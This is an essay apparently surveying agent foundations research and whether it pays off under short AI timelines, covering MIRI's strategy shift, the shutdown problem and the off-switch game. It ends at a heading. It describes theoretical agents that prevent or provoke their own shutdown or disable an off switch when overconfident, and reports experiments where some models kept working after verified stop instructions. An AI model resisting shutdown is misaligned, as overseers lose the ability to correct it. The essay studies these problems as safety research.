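# Is foundational agent theory worth doing if powerful AI arrives soon?

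## What agent foundations is and why its timing is disputed

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents, goals, beliefs and safe delegation are. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve some goal, including people, chess programs and AI systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers use mathematics and philosophy to look for results that hold for any mind, whatever it is made of. The field is a branch of alignment research, the wider effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Agent foundations researchers hope that a good theory of agents would let people build very capable systems safely.

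Agent foundations research moves slowly, and powerful AI may arrive before it is finished. AI systems have also begun to do alignment research themselves. As a result, people who agree about the dangers of AI now disagree about whether the theory is still worth doing.

### An agent inside the world it reasons about

Standard theories of rational choice put the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates such an agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, so he can compare every sequence of button presses and choose the best one. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

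Emmy, their other character, lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her head is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. In the standard account of learning, a reasoner starts with a list of complete candidate worlds and crosses off those that the evidence rules out. That account already fails for Emmy, because she cannot store even one entry on the list.

Her own choice is also a fact about the world, which causes a stranger problem. Suppose a program must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It searches for a mathematical proof that taking the five would earn it more money. If it finds one, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant show that, given enough time to search, it always takes the five, even though the ten is worth more.

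The reason lies in the statement "if the program takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If a proof of that statement existed, the program would find it and take the five. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second half, because logicians count a conditional as true when its "if" part is false. The program can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, whenever one can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and the program finds it and takes the five. Longer thinking does not help, because that is how the program finds the proof.

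Nobody is likely to build this particular program, but the example shows that theorists have no satisfactory account of what "if I did the other thing" means for a reasoner that can know its own behaviour.

### An agent that should let people switch it off

Demski and Garrabrant call another group of problems "robust delegation", which concerns how an agent can safely hand power to a successor more intelligent than itself. People who build AI systems smarter than themselves would face these problems, and the off switch is the simplest example. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

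An agent with almost any goal achieves more of it by staying on, so the obvious remedy is to give the agent some reward for shutting down once the programmers press the button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved that this goes wrong if the reward is too small and also if it is too large. Some made-up numbers show why. Let normal operation be worth 10 to the agent, and let the chance that the programmers press the button be one half. By tampering, the agent can cut that chance to one in ten or raise it to nine in ten, but tampering takes 1 off the value of normal operation. The agent's expected value is then:

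| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the pressing | Cause the pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for being shut down is small, the agent does best by stopping the programmers from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is large, by getting itself shut down, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm them. The agent leaves the button alone only when the reward roughly equals the value of continuing to run.

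Soares and colleagues then tried a rule that keeps adjusting the reward so that the two cases always balance. This removes the incentives in the table but creates others. An agent following the rule acts as though nobody will ever press the button, so it will not give up even a tiny amount of reward to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button too. It can also gain by arranging a shutdown after bad luck. If a coin toss gives a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, the agent can build an arm that presses the button on tails, and it calculates that this raises its expected reward from 5 to 10. Soares and colleagues ended by calling the problem "wide-open".

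*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) takes a rival approach, starting from a machine that knows it may be wrong about its own goal and so has a reason to let a human turn it off. Soares and colleagues had already doubted that such uncertainty would be enough. In their example, a system is sure that it should maximise people's inner satisfaction and unsure only about what satisfies them. It would study which drugs work best and resist anyone who tried to stop it from handing them out.

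Thornley later proved theorems that cover a wider class of agents. Roughly, agents that prefer the shutdown button unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and agents that prefer it pressed will try to get it pressed. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference, and the more patient they are, the more they will sacrifice to act on it. An agent can avoid this behavior only if it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions, so the conditions suggest where to look for a safe design. In a first pass through the conditions, Thornley found none that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and whose violation would clearly help.

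### Theory and experiment on the same question

Empirical alignment research makes claims that experiments on existing systems can check. For example, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested whether AI agents stop when told to. They inserted an instruction to stop into recordings of agents working on programming tasks, then noted what the model under test did next. Each model could check a digital signature to verify that the instruction came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for one small open model on the second set. Some models confirmed that the instruction was genuine and kept working anyway.

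These figures describe seven models and six wordings of the request, and the differences between the three settings suggest caution about a fourth. Thornley's theorems apply to any agent that meets their conditions, including agents far more capable than today's, but they leave open whether a real system will meet them. (Thornley is also one of the researchers behind *ShutdownMod*, so the two kinds of work are hardly rival camps.)

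*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) disputes Thornley's assumption that an agent cares about tampering with the shutdown button only for its consequences. Thorstad replies that an agent with some regard for human wishes would also care about the tampering itself, much as his dog would rather eat what it has picked up on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that something may be going badly wrong. He concludes that the theorems need substantial extra assumptions before they support fears of catastrophe. He also thinks little follows from the most comprehensive earlier experiment, since no model in it was in a position to do significant harm. His objection to Thornley seems right, but it does not refute the theorems, and the question becomes whether future systems will be the sort of agent they describe.

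Some theorists see no use for experiments. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares his work to the early theory of computation, which Alan Turing developed in 1936 without running experiments. Altair is worried about agents that do not exist yet, and he says existing models do not display what he is trying to understand. A commenter replied that humans and current models are both available as test cases, and asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency that explains nothing about either. That objection is stronger against predictions about real AI systems than against theorems about a specified kind of agent.

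### Why the calendar matters

Transformative AI means AI able to do most research and economic work, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. A person's timelines are their beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. Someone has short timelines if they expect it within about five years and long timelines if they expect it in fifteen years or more.

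Short timelines seem to weaken the case for agent foundations. Soares and colleagues posed the off-switch problem in 2015, and nine years later Thornley was still looking for a condition to relax. If transformative AI is five years away, research that moves this slowly will probably not be ready in time.

Meanwhile AI systems do more and more research. According to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford 2026), METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimates that the pace of AI improvement at the developer Anthropic has doubled in the past year, largely because AI speeds up the company's internal work. In mathematics, *AI #196*, a newsletter issue of November 2026, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

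Automated alignment research is alignment research that AI systems do mostly or wholly by themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults in language models, including deception and flattery of the user. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model and used the benchmark scores to improve the method. The best methods reduced all ten faults and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results.

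Chen and colleagues chose these faults because public benchmarks already measure them, and they contrast the faults with alignment problems whose answers people find hard to judge. Agent foundations is surely one of the hard-to-judge problems, since there is no benchmark for scoring a definition of "goal".

### Two questions, five views

The dispute conflates two questions. One is whether people can finish enough of this slow theoretical work in time to affect how developers build transformative AI. The other is whether automation makes human conceptual clarity matter more or less. The result on human starting ideas is some evidence that it matters less, though only for faults with a benchmark. But somebody has to tell automated researchers what to work on and recognise a solution, and this gets harder as the problem gets vaguer.

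A person can answer no to the first question and still say "more" to the second, as Vladimir Nesov (2025) does in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He defends work with "no hope at all of becoming practical for decades" if humans must do it alone, because partial progress lets people direct AI researchers towards it later. Without it, he argues, people would have to rely more completely on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. The opposite answers are also consistent. Someone with long timelines may expect human theorists to finish and also think that AI systems will need no conceptual help from them. So an argument about dates cannot settle the matter alone.

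There are five views on these questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced both *Embedded Agency* and *Corrigibility*, has concluded that nobody can finish the theory in time. Nesov and those who agree with him want to give AI researchers the unfinished theory as a set of directions. A third group would automate empirical alignment research first and leave the conceptual problems to the resulting AI systems. A fourth would have theorists focus on results that developers can use within a few years. The fifth group sees theory as insurance in case AI progress slows or governments pause it. The reasoning for this view appears in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which argues that one should weigh both how likely each timeline is and how much good the work would do in it.

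People who hold these views part on five points:

- whether the theory needs years of calendar time that extra researchers cannot shorten, which matters most to MIRI's conclusion;
- whether people can tell sound conceptual research from convincing errors when no experiment or formal proof decides the matter;
- how far AI mathematicians can speed up a field that, as Altair admits, is still working out which mathematical objects to study;
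- whether a half-finished theory is worth anything, to human developers or to AI researchers who might continue it;
- whether anyone with enough computing power will set AI researchers to work on theory at all.

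## The view that the theory cannot be finished in time: MIRI's conclusion

MIRI made agent foundations its main work from 2013. In 2024 it parted with its agent foundations team, and it now spends most of its effort persuading governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Few people know the theory better than MIRI's researchers, so their change of mind is evidence about whether it is worth doing. They said in 2020 that a research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2024 that the whole alignment field was moving too slowly to succeed in time, but they have not said that theory is worthless.

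### From mathematics to engineering

MIRI had previously done only pure theory, but in 2016 it planned to split its time between agent foundations and a new agenda on machine learning (MIRI 2016). A year later its senior staff decided that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, might come sooner than they had thought. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) they still gave medium to high probability to a world without AGI in 2035, but wrote that an earlier date changes which research can produce useful results before AGI arrives.

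MIRI responded by starting a different kind of research, which Nate Soares (2018), then head of the institute, described in *2018 Update*. Developers train today's AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers little by little to improve its answers. Nobody designs the reasoning that results. Soares wanted methods that would apply as broadly but that people could understand from the start. His team built software to test its ideas and did not expect to compete with ordinary machine learning on practical tasks. MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results, partly because it feared helping others build AGI faster.

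The new programme was supposed to be quicker. Previously, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician, but now it could use good engineers too. Its work on agent foundations continued at the same time.

Both kinds of work aimed at what Soares called "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example is infinity. At ten he could not make sense of "8 plus infinity", and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty he could, although he was no cleverer than they were, because he had learned the better concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out. MIRI hoped to do the same for words like "optimisation" and "alignment", so that whoever built AGI would see the problem clearly. Finishing the theory in this sense did not require a blueprint for a safe machine. Soares thought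 it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion before the deadline, and he wrote that nobody on the new programme expected it to die soon.

### What failed in 2020

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Part of the trouble was that they felt they were moving too slowly given how soon AGI might come. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and some staff stayed on to try to rescue the project.

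This verdict did not cover agent foundations. The same document names two pieces of theory as MIRI's most interesting public work of that year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose list of possible worlds may leave out the real one, a difficulty close to Emmy's in *Embedded Agency*.

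The failure is still relevant to theory because Soares had said that the engineering grew out of agent foundations, and that anyone unmoved by MIRI's earlier mathematics would probably not care for it. With plenty of money and several years, MIRI did not turn its ideas into tools it was satisfied with. That is moderate evidence that the ideas are hard to use quickly, and weaker evidence that they are wrong.

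Secrecy may partly explain MIRI's slow progress. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that his impression was that this slows it down a lot. Some at MIRI disagreed. If Demski is right, researchers working in the open could make faster progress than MIRI did in those years.

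### The argument of 2024

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and kept its agent foundations team the same size. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, set out the resulting position in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

MIRI's argument starts from its view that current knowledge of how to align smarter-than-human systems falls vastly short of what is likely needed. It counts its own work among the efforts that have disappointed it. MIRI also thinks most other alignment researchers work on topics that miss the central difficulties or assume them away, so the field's great growth does little to reassure it.

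In the fall of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. One researcher answered 52, which raised the mean a good deal. If there were ten respondents, for example, the mean without that answer would be 10.4. The median implies AGI around 2032, whereas in 2017 MIRI had thought 2035 might well pass without it, and MIRI's research had meanwhile fallen behind.

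Nine years is a medium timeline by this field's standards, so the conclusion does not require an extreme forecast. It only requires that the remaining work take longer than nine years. A member of MIRI's staff, replying to comments on the update, went further and described a solution as "very likely generations away". Anyone who believes that would reach the same conclusion if the timeline were twenty years. Soares also argues that some of the work would take years however many researchers joined, so hiring more people would not be enough.

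MIRI also believes that smarter-than-human AI will very likely kill everyone if people build it before they can align it. If the theory cannot be finished in time, the remaining option is not to build it. MIRI therefore made its first objective an international agreement to halt progress towards such systems until understanding has improved drastically. If governments will not agree to that yet, it wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later.

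MIRI thought policy was "very unlikely to save us", but it turned to policy because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. It had lost hope in technical solutions and gained some hope in public opinion. ChatGPT had drawn wide public attention to AI, prominent AI scientists had warned of extinction, and senators were asking witnesses for their probability of doom. About half of MIRI's case for changing strategy therefore rested on public opinion rather than on the merits of research.

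MIRI kept research on its list of objectives, in third place. Bourgon wrote that MIRI had grown more pessimistic about technical work producing results if policy failed to give the field more time. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote and wanted research to keep a larger share.

The theorists left that June. According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in the time available. Senior leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways. The newsletter praises the team's "stellar work". A staff member explained in the comments that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member personally considered its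 existence a net good. In its end-of-year update for 2024, MIRI wrote that research both at MIRI and in the larger field had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

So MIRI did reach a negative judgement about agent foundations in particular, but it was about what MIRI should fund. An organisation can think a line of research is good and still expect to do more good elsewhere.

### Smarter humans first

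Yudkowsky and Soares hold a stronger view, which Bourgon records in a footnote and does not attribute to MIRI as a whole. They think humanity should first enhance human intelligence, for instance by uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer), and leave technical alignment to the smarter people who result, rather than attempt it at its present level of intelligence. Soares also argues that regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to go ahead with superintelligent AI, while enhancing people carries far lower risks and has clearer criteria for success.

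A longer timeline or a pause would make agent foundations worth doing if the only obstacle is a shortage of years, but it would not help the present theorists much if they are not clever enough to finish the theory.

But enhancement would be too slow without a long halt to AI development. A commenter on the update estimated that selecting embryos for intelligence would take decades to generations. Another replied that geneticists already know enough variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points through editing. Even if the second commenter is right, the child would need some twenty years to grow up and learn the subject, and MIRI's median forecast was nine years away. It is also unclear why present theorists should stop in the meantime, since, as a critic of the June decision pointed out, their smarter successors would presumably like some prior work to start from.

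The claim about intelligence is also hard to test. One commenter noted that nobody had yet tried training people for alignment over several years, as universities do for ordinary degrees, and thought this should be tried before giving up. That seems fair, though the training would take up much of the nine years.

### Could the missing ideas come suddenly?

The most developed reply in those comments disputes that slow progress means no solution will be found in time. Its writer thought people might solve technical alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years and perhaps much sooner. The writer estimated that only ten to twenty people had developed their own approach to the problem, and that many of them started from similar assumptions, so their failure would be weak evidence about what others might find.

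The writer's example is the ether, the medium that physicists in the late 1800s supposed light travelled through. They spent decades looking for it because they took absolute rest for granted. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never gave up the old notions of space and time, even after Einstein published. When a whole field shares a mistaken assumption, progress can look impossible until somebody drops it. Newton and Darwin also seemed to transform their subjects suddenly. So the writer wanted more people to develop their own angles on alignment, and worried that MIRI was mistaking the limits of its own framework for the limits of the subject.

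MIRI's own records give this reply some support. In 2017 it published forecasts of its progress in five areas of theory beside the progress it thought it had made, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"):

| Area | 2015 forecast | 2015 result | 2016 forecast | 2016 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about mathematics, and learning from inside the world | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
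| Trusting a more intelligent successor | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Staying safe when the designers have made mistakes | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Giving an AI the right goals | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

MIRI scored its own progress, so the scores deserve some scepticism. Still, progress on trusting a successor jumped in a year when Soares expected almost none, the sort of surprise the commenter had in mind. But the two areas in the bottom rows, which are closest to the design of a safe machine, never scored above 2, and three of the four forecasts for them were too high.

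The examples from the history of science are weaker evidence than they seem. They are all successes, and a list of fields that stayed stuck for a century would be at least as long. In the case of the ether, the sudden step came after decades of experiments that failed to find it. Anyone could check the results of those experiments, whereas a mistaken concept of agency is harder to detect.

The chance of finishing in time also depends on how many ideas are missing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a field of the present size produces one breakthrough of the necessary kind every fifty years on average, at unpredictable times. The chance of at least one within nine years is then about 16%, and the chance of at least two is about 1%. If more people with more varied ideas raised the rate to one every ten years, the chances would be about 59% and 23%. The commenter's optimism is therefore reasonable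 if a single wrong assumption is holding everyone up. If the theory needs several new ideas, MIRI's pessimism is still reasonable, even if each idea comes suddenly. Nobody knows which is the case, and that alone makes "very unlikely" seem too confident.

Another commenter had argued since 2011 that MIRI was too sure it could solve alignment quickly, and now thought it was probably too sure of the opposite. The commenter put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half and considered that more than enough to justify something like a pause. This suggests that one can support MIRI's policy without being as pessimistic as MIRI, although the staff member who replied to comments said that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without that pessimism.

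The decision about research depends more on the chance that theorists succeed in time. If that chance is one in a thousand, dropping the research loses little, but if it is one in ten, a few theorists' salaries are well worth paying, even for an organisation that spends most of its money on policy.

### MIRI and its theorists since

MIRI has not changed its conclusion. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Soares and Yudkowsky, 2025) argues that superintelligence will kill everyone if any group builds it with anything like current techniques and understanding. MIRI's governance researchers drafted a treaty to prevent that. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described a communications team and a governance team, and mentioned "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" in one sentence.

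Lack of money does not explain MIRI's shift from theory to policy. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Yet the latest posts on its website in September 2026 were about policy memos, a news channel on AI and a workshop on technical governance. One memo, written for policymakers, concerns an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in geometry by itself, which a theorist might take as a sign that theory is about to speed up.

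People at MIRI still think well of the old work. Duncan Sabien, an employee giving his own view under MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas became basic to how people discuss agency. He said a larger research push, which he dates to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had yielded "(essentially) nothing".

Demski did not accept that the theory had run out of time. After losing his job, he wrote that he expected to continue working on agent foundations, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised. His main programme is to work out when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that make it safe. He treats this as part of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another, including when people can justifiably trust AI. He also wanted to use current AI systems to speed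 up safety research.

Others tried to find the team a new home. A group called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former members but received relatively little, so individuals were left to apply on their own. A commenter on the January update had complained that MIRI's giving up "severely demoralized" young people who might have worked on the problem. Another replied that MIRI should do what it thinks will work and not feign hope to keep others trying. The second commenter is right about honesty, but MIRI's argument tends to obscure the fact that losing theorists makes its forecast that theory will come too late more likely to be true.

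One of the people who helped the theorists reorganise had earlier drafted an open letter, never published, asking MIRI to keep them. The letter's main reason was that AI systems might soon be able to help with research, and that this kind of theory should be ready when they can. Bourgon's update compares the pace of human researchers with the time available and does not discuss the possibility that AI systems might help.

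## The view that unfinished theory can direct AI researchers

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025), Vladimir Nesov assumes that AI systems will eventually do much of alignment research, first with human help and then perhaps alone. Whoever decides what they work on can only choose among lines of research that people have already described clearly enough to hand over. He argues that all human research changes those options, so a theorist with no chance of finishing a theory can still affect what AI researchers do.

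On this view, human research helps people judge whether AI researchers should pursue a subject and, if so, give them better instructions. An AI system told only to "make advanced AI safe" has to rely on its own judgement about which problems matter and what would count as solving them. If people give it an unfinished theory of when an agent can trust its successor, it has definitions to repair and a record of failed approaches. Nesov describes today's human research as the data for aligning early AI-driven research.

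Someone who is sure that transformative AI is two years away can accept the argument, but it does need a period in which AI systems are good enough to extend a theory and still follow directions. Several commenters on the post questioned this assumption. Kajus called it a big "if", and Haiku thought that the AI people want to enlist is itself misaligned and cannot be trusted. Nesov's argument is strongest against this objection, because giving the AI no directions would require trusting it even more. But a misaligned system could still mislead its users while working on the assigned problem, so the argument also depends on whether humans can check the results.

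Nesov thinks the point applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained network) and AI control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy system can do) may be useful soon anyway.

### What a head start is worth

This view is weak if it means only that theorists save labour by doing the first few years of the work before AI systems do the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that a theory needs 30 researcher-years and AI researchers work 50 times faster than people. Starting from nothing, the AI researchers need about 31 weeks. If humans have already done three of the 30 years, they need about 28 weeks, so three years of human work save about three weeks.

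The time saved depends on how fast the AI researchers work. It would be seven months at five times human speed and two days at 500 times. So the head start is worth least in the scenarios Nesov has in mind, where AI research is most powerful.

Work that nobody can speed up is an exception. Another commenter, avturchin, draws a comparison with ageing research, much of which consists of collecting data about very slow processes. Measurements that people take now will be useful to a later AI, which could not have taken them any faster. Agent theory needs no such measurements, so this argument supports doing it now only if some of the thinking also needs calendar time, as Soares believes.

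The case for unfinished theory must therefore be that it can direct AI researchers. With the same numbers, suppose that AI researchers without guidance have a 50% chance of spending a whole run on a wrong formulation of the problem before anyone notices. The expected waste is then about 15 weeks, five times what the human labour saved. If nobody notices, people may build something on the wrong theory, which is far worse than a delay.

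The commenter Mis-Understandings says that if AI help is near, the most important things to have ready are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it will ultimately work. Both favour starting with the hardest part of a theory. Completing 10% of it by proving the easiest theorems would be a poor use of the time. Nikola Jurkovic, another commenter, says that projects heavy in engineering should wait until engineering takes little work.

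### The off-switch game as a specification

A specification states what a solution must satisfy, precisely enough to direct a researcher and to check the result. "Build a machine that lets people switch it off" is too vague to be a specification. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, replaces it with a small game, and shows what unfinished theory can offer the next researcher who works on it.

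A robot is considering an action. It wants whatever is good for the human, but it does not know how good the action would be. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot defers to a human who never makes mistakes, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot does best by leaving the switch alone.

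The robot gains because the human's choice gives it information. If she presses the switch, the action was probably bad. A switch that went off at random would give the robot no such information, so it would have no reason to leave the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action has some chance of being good and some of being bad, even if it is almost certain that the action is good.

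Real humans make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad, then deferring is worth 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 6 − 10*p*. Acting at once is worth 2, so it is better than deferring when *p* exceeds 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability *q* (at least one half), acting is worth 10(2*q* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*q* − *p*), so deferring is better when *p* is less than 1 − *q*. When the good and bad outcomes are equally large, the robot therefore defers as long as it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

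| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer, human never errs | Defer, human errs 5% of the time | Defer, human errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 7.9 |

A robot that is 60% confident defers in every case shown. At 99% it defers only to a human who never errs.

Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also worked out a formula for a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, assuming that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

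incentive to defer = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

Here *r* measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the quality of the human's judgment. The second is the robot's expected loss if her interventions were random.

An AI researcher could use this to recompute the thresholds, prove the theorem in Lean, and change one assumption at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds. It could also rule out simplistic solutions, such as making the robot as uncertain as possible so that it defers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it less useful, and the loss grows faster when it has more actions to choose from.

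Human researchers have already used the game in this way. *Corrigibility* asked for agents that accept shutdown, and the game gave people a particular model to generalise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human error follows a particular pattern, calling both typically unrealistic. It shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, for any beliefs and any kind of human irrationality.

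In later work, the robot and the human can have different information. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues showed that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. For example, a robot may know that an action is safe but expect the human, who lacks that information, to stop it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts this setting and offers a small set of goals that guarantee an agent accepts correction in it. It also defines a functioning off switch exactly, as one where the agent ends up off if it waits and the human says "off".

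This is modest evidence for Nesov's view. A simple model that its inventors called "far from the end of the story" has guided research by several other groups for nearly a decade. But those groups were made up of people who chose to work on it themselves.

### How a correct theorem can mislead

Nobody disputes the proof in the off-switch game, but the theorem covers only robots and humans that meet its assumptions. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers three of these assumptions implausibly strong. The robot must maximise expected utility, which means choosing the option with the best average outcome by its own estimates. It must be certain that it will revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability, and it must have perfect access to the human's actual preferences.

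If either assumption about the robot's reasoning fails, the robot may not want to learn what the human thinks. An agent can rationally avoid information if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, because the information might be misleading, or if it is not sure it will reason properly once it has the information. Neth thinks advanced systems would doubt their own reasoning in this way, since following the standard rule exactly is computationally intractable and any physical machine can malfunction.

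His objection about access to preferences is simpler. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so the average is 40 and the chance that she would like it is 90%. If Alice always answers truthfully and Rob always hears her correctly, asking first is worth 40.5, slightly more than booking without asking. If her answer is instead misleading with probability *e*, because the line is noisy or she is fooling herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so Rob does better by booking without asking once *e* exceeds about 1.2%.

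Rob still values information. With a 2% error rate, he would be happy to hear Alice's answer, but he would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth points out that making Rob more confident can produce a similar case for any error rate above zero.

Rob may be right to ignore Alice if his confidence is justified, but a robot whose confidence is wrong is dangerous. In the earlier example, suppose the true probability that the action is good is 0.6, but the robot puts it at 0.99, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it disables the switch. At the true odds, acting is worth only 2 and deferring is worth 5.5. The game was meant to spare designers from having to write down human preferences correctly. Neth replies that they must now give the robot the right starting beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

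*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic problem that the robot in the game already wants what is good for the human, and nobody knows how to build a machine with that goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that the human is the robot's only source of information about what is good. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a result by Milli and colleagues that when humans are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what they want can serve them better than one that follows orders. A designer may therefore have to give up some obedience to get better results.

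A proof in Lean would not have revealed any of this, because Lean checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, not whether Alice answers truthfully or whether real AI systems maximise anything. Neth describes the result as a dilemma. Strong assumptions allow interesting guarantees about agents that may never exist, while weak assumptions cover more agents but let us prove little about them.

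Other theorems about shutdown have the same weakness. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár proved that in certain new situations an agent will very probably avoid being shut down. Thorstad explains that they assume every goal that fits the agent's training is equally likely, however differently those goals apply outside it. Swapping two rewards turns any goal that favours shutdown into an equally likely goal that favours staying on. When many such swaps are possible, shutdown is very improbable. Thorstad replies that an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one. If he is right, an AI researcher told to build on the theorem could have produced many correct results of little use.

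Agents can also meet a precise target in a way that nobody wanted. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who built on Thornley's work and trained agents to have no preference between a longer life and a shorter one. Each agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that changes how long the game lasts. Cullen and colleagues score an agent on whether it picks each length of game equally often, and on what share of the available coins it collects for the length it picked. Their agents did almost perfectly on both. But suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100. An agent that picks each game half the time and collects every available coin gets a perfect score, but it averages 50.5 coins when it could have had 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Because they wrote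 it as a formula, Thorstad could show how large the gap can become.

### Do AI researchers need directions?

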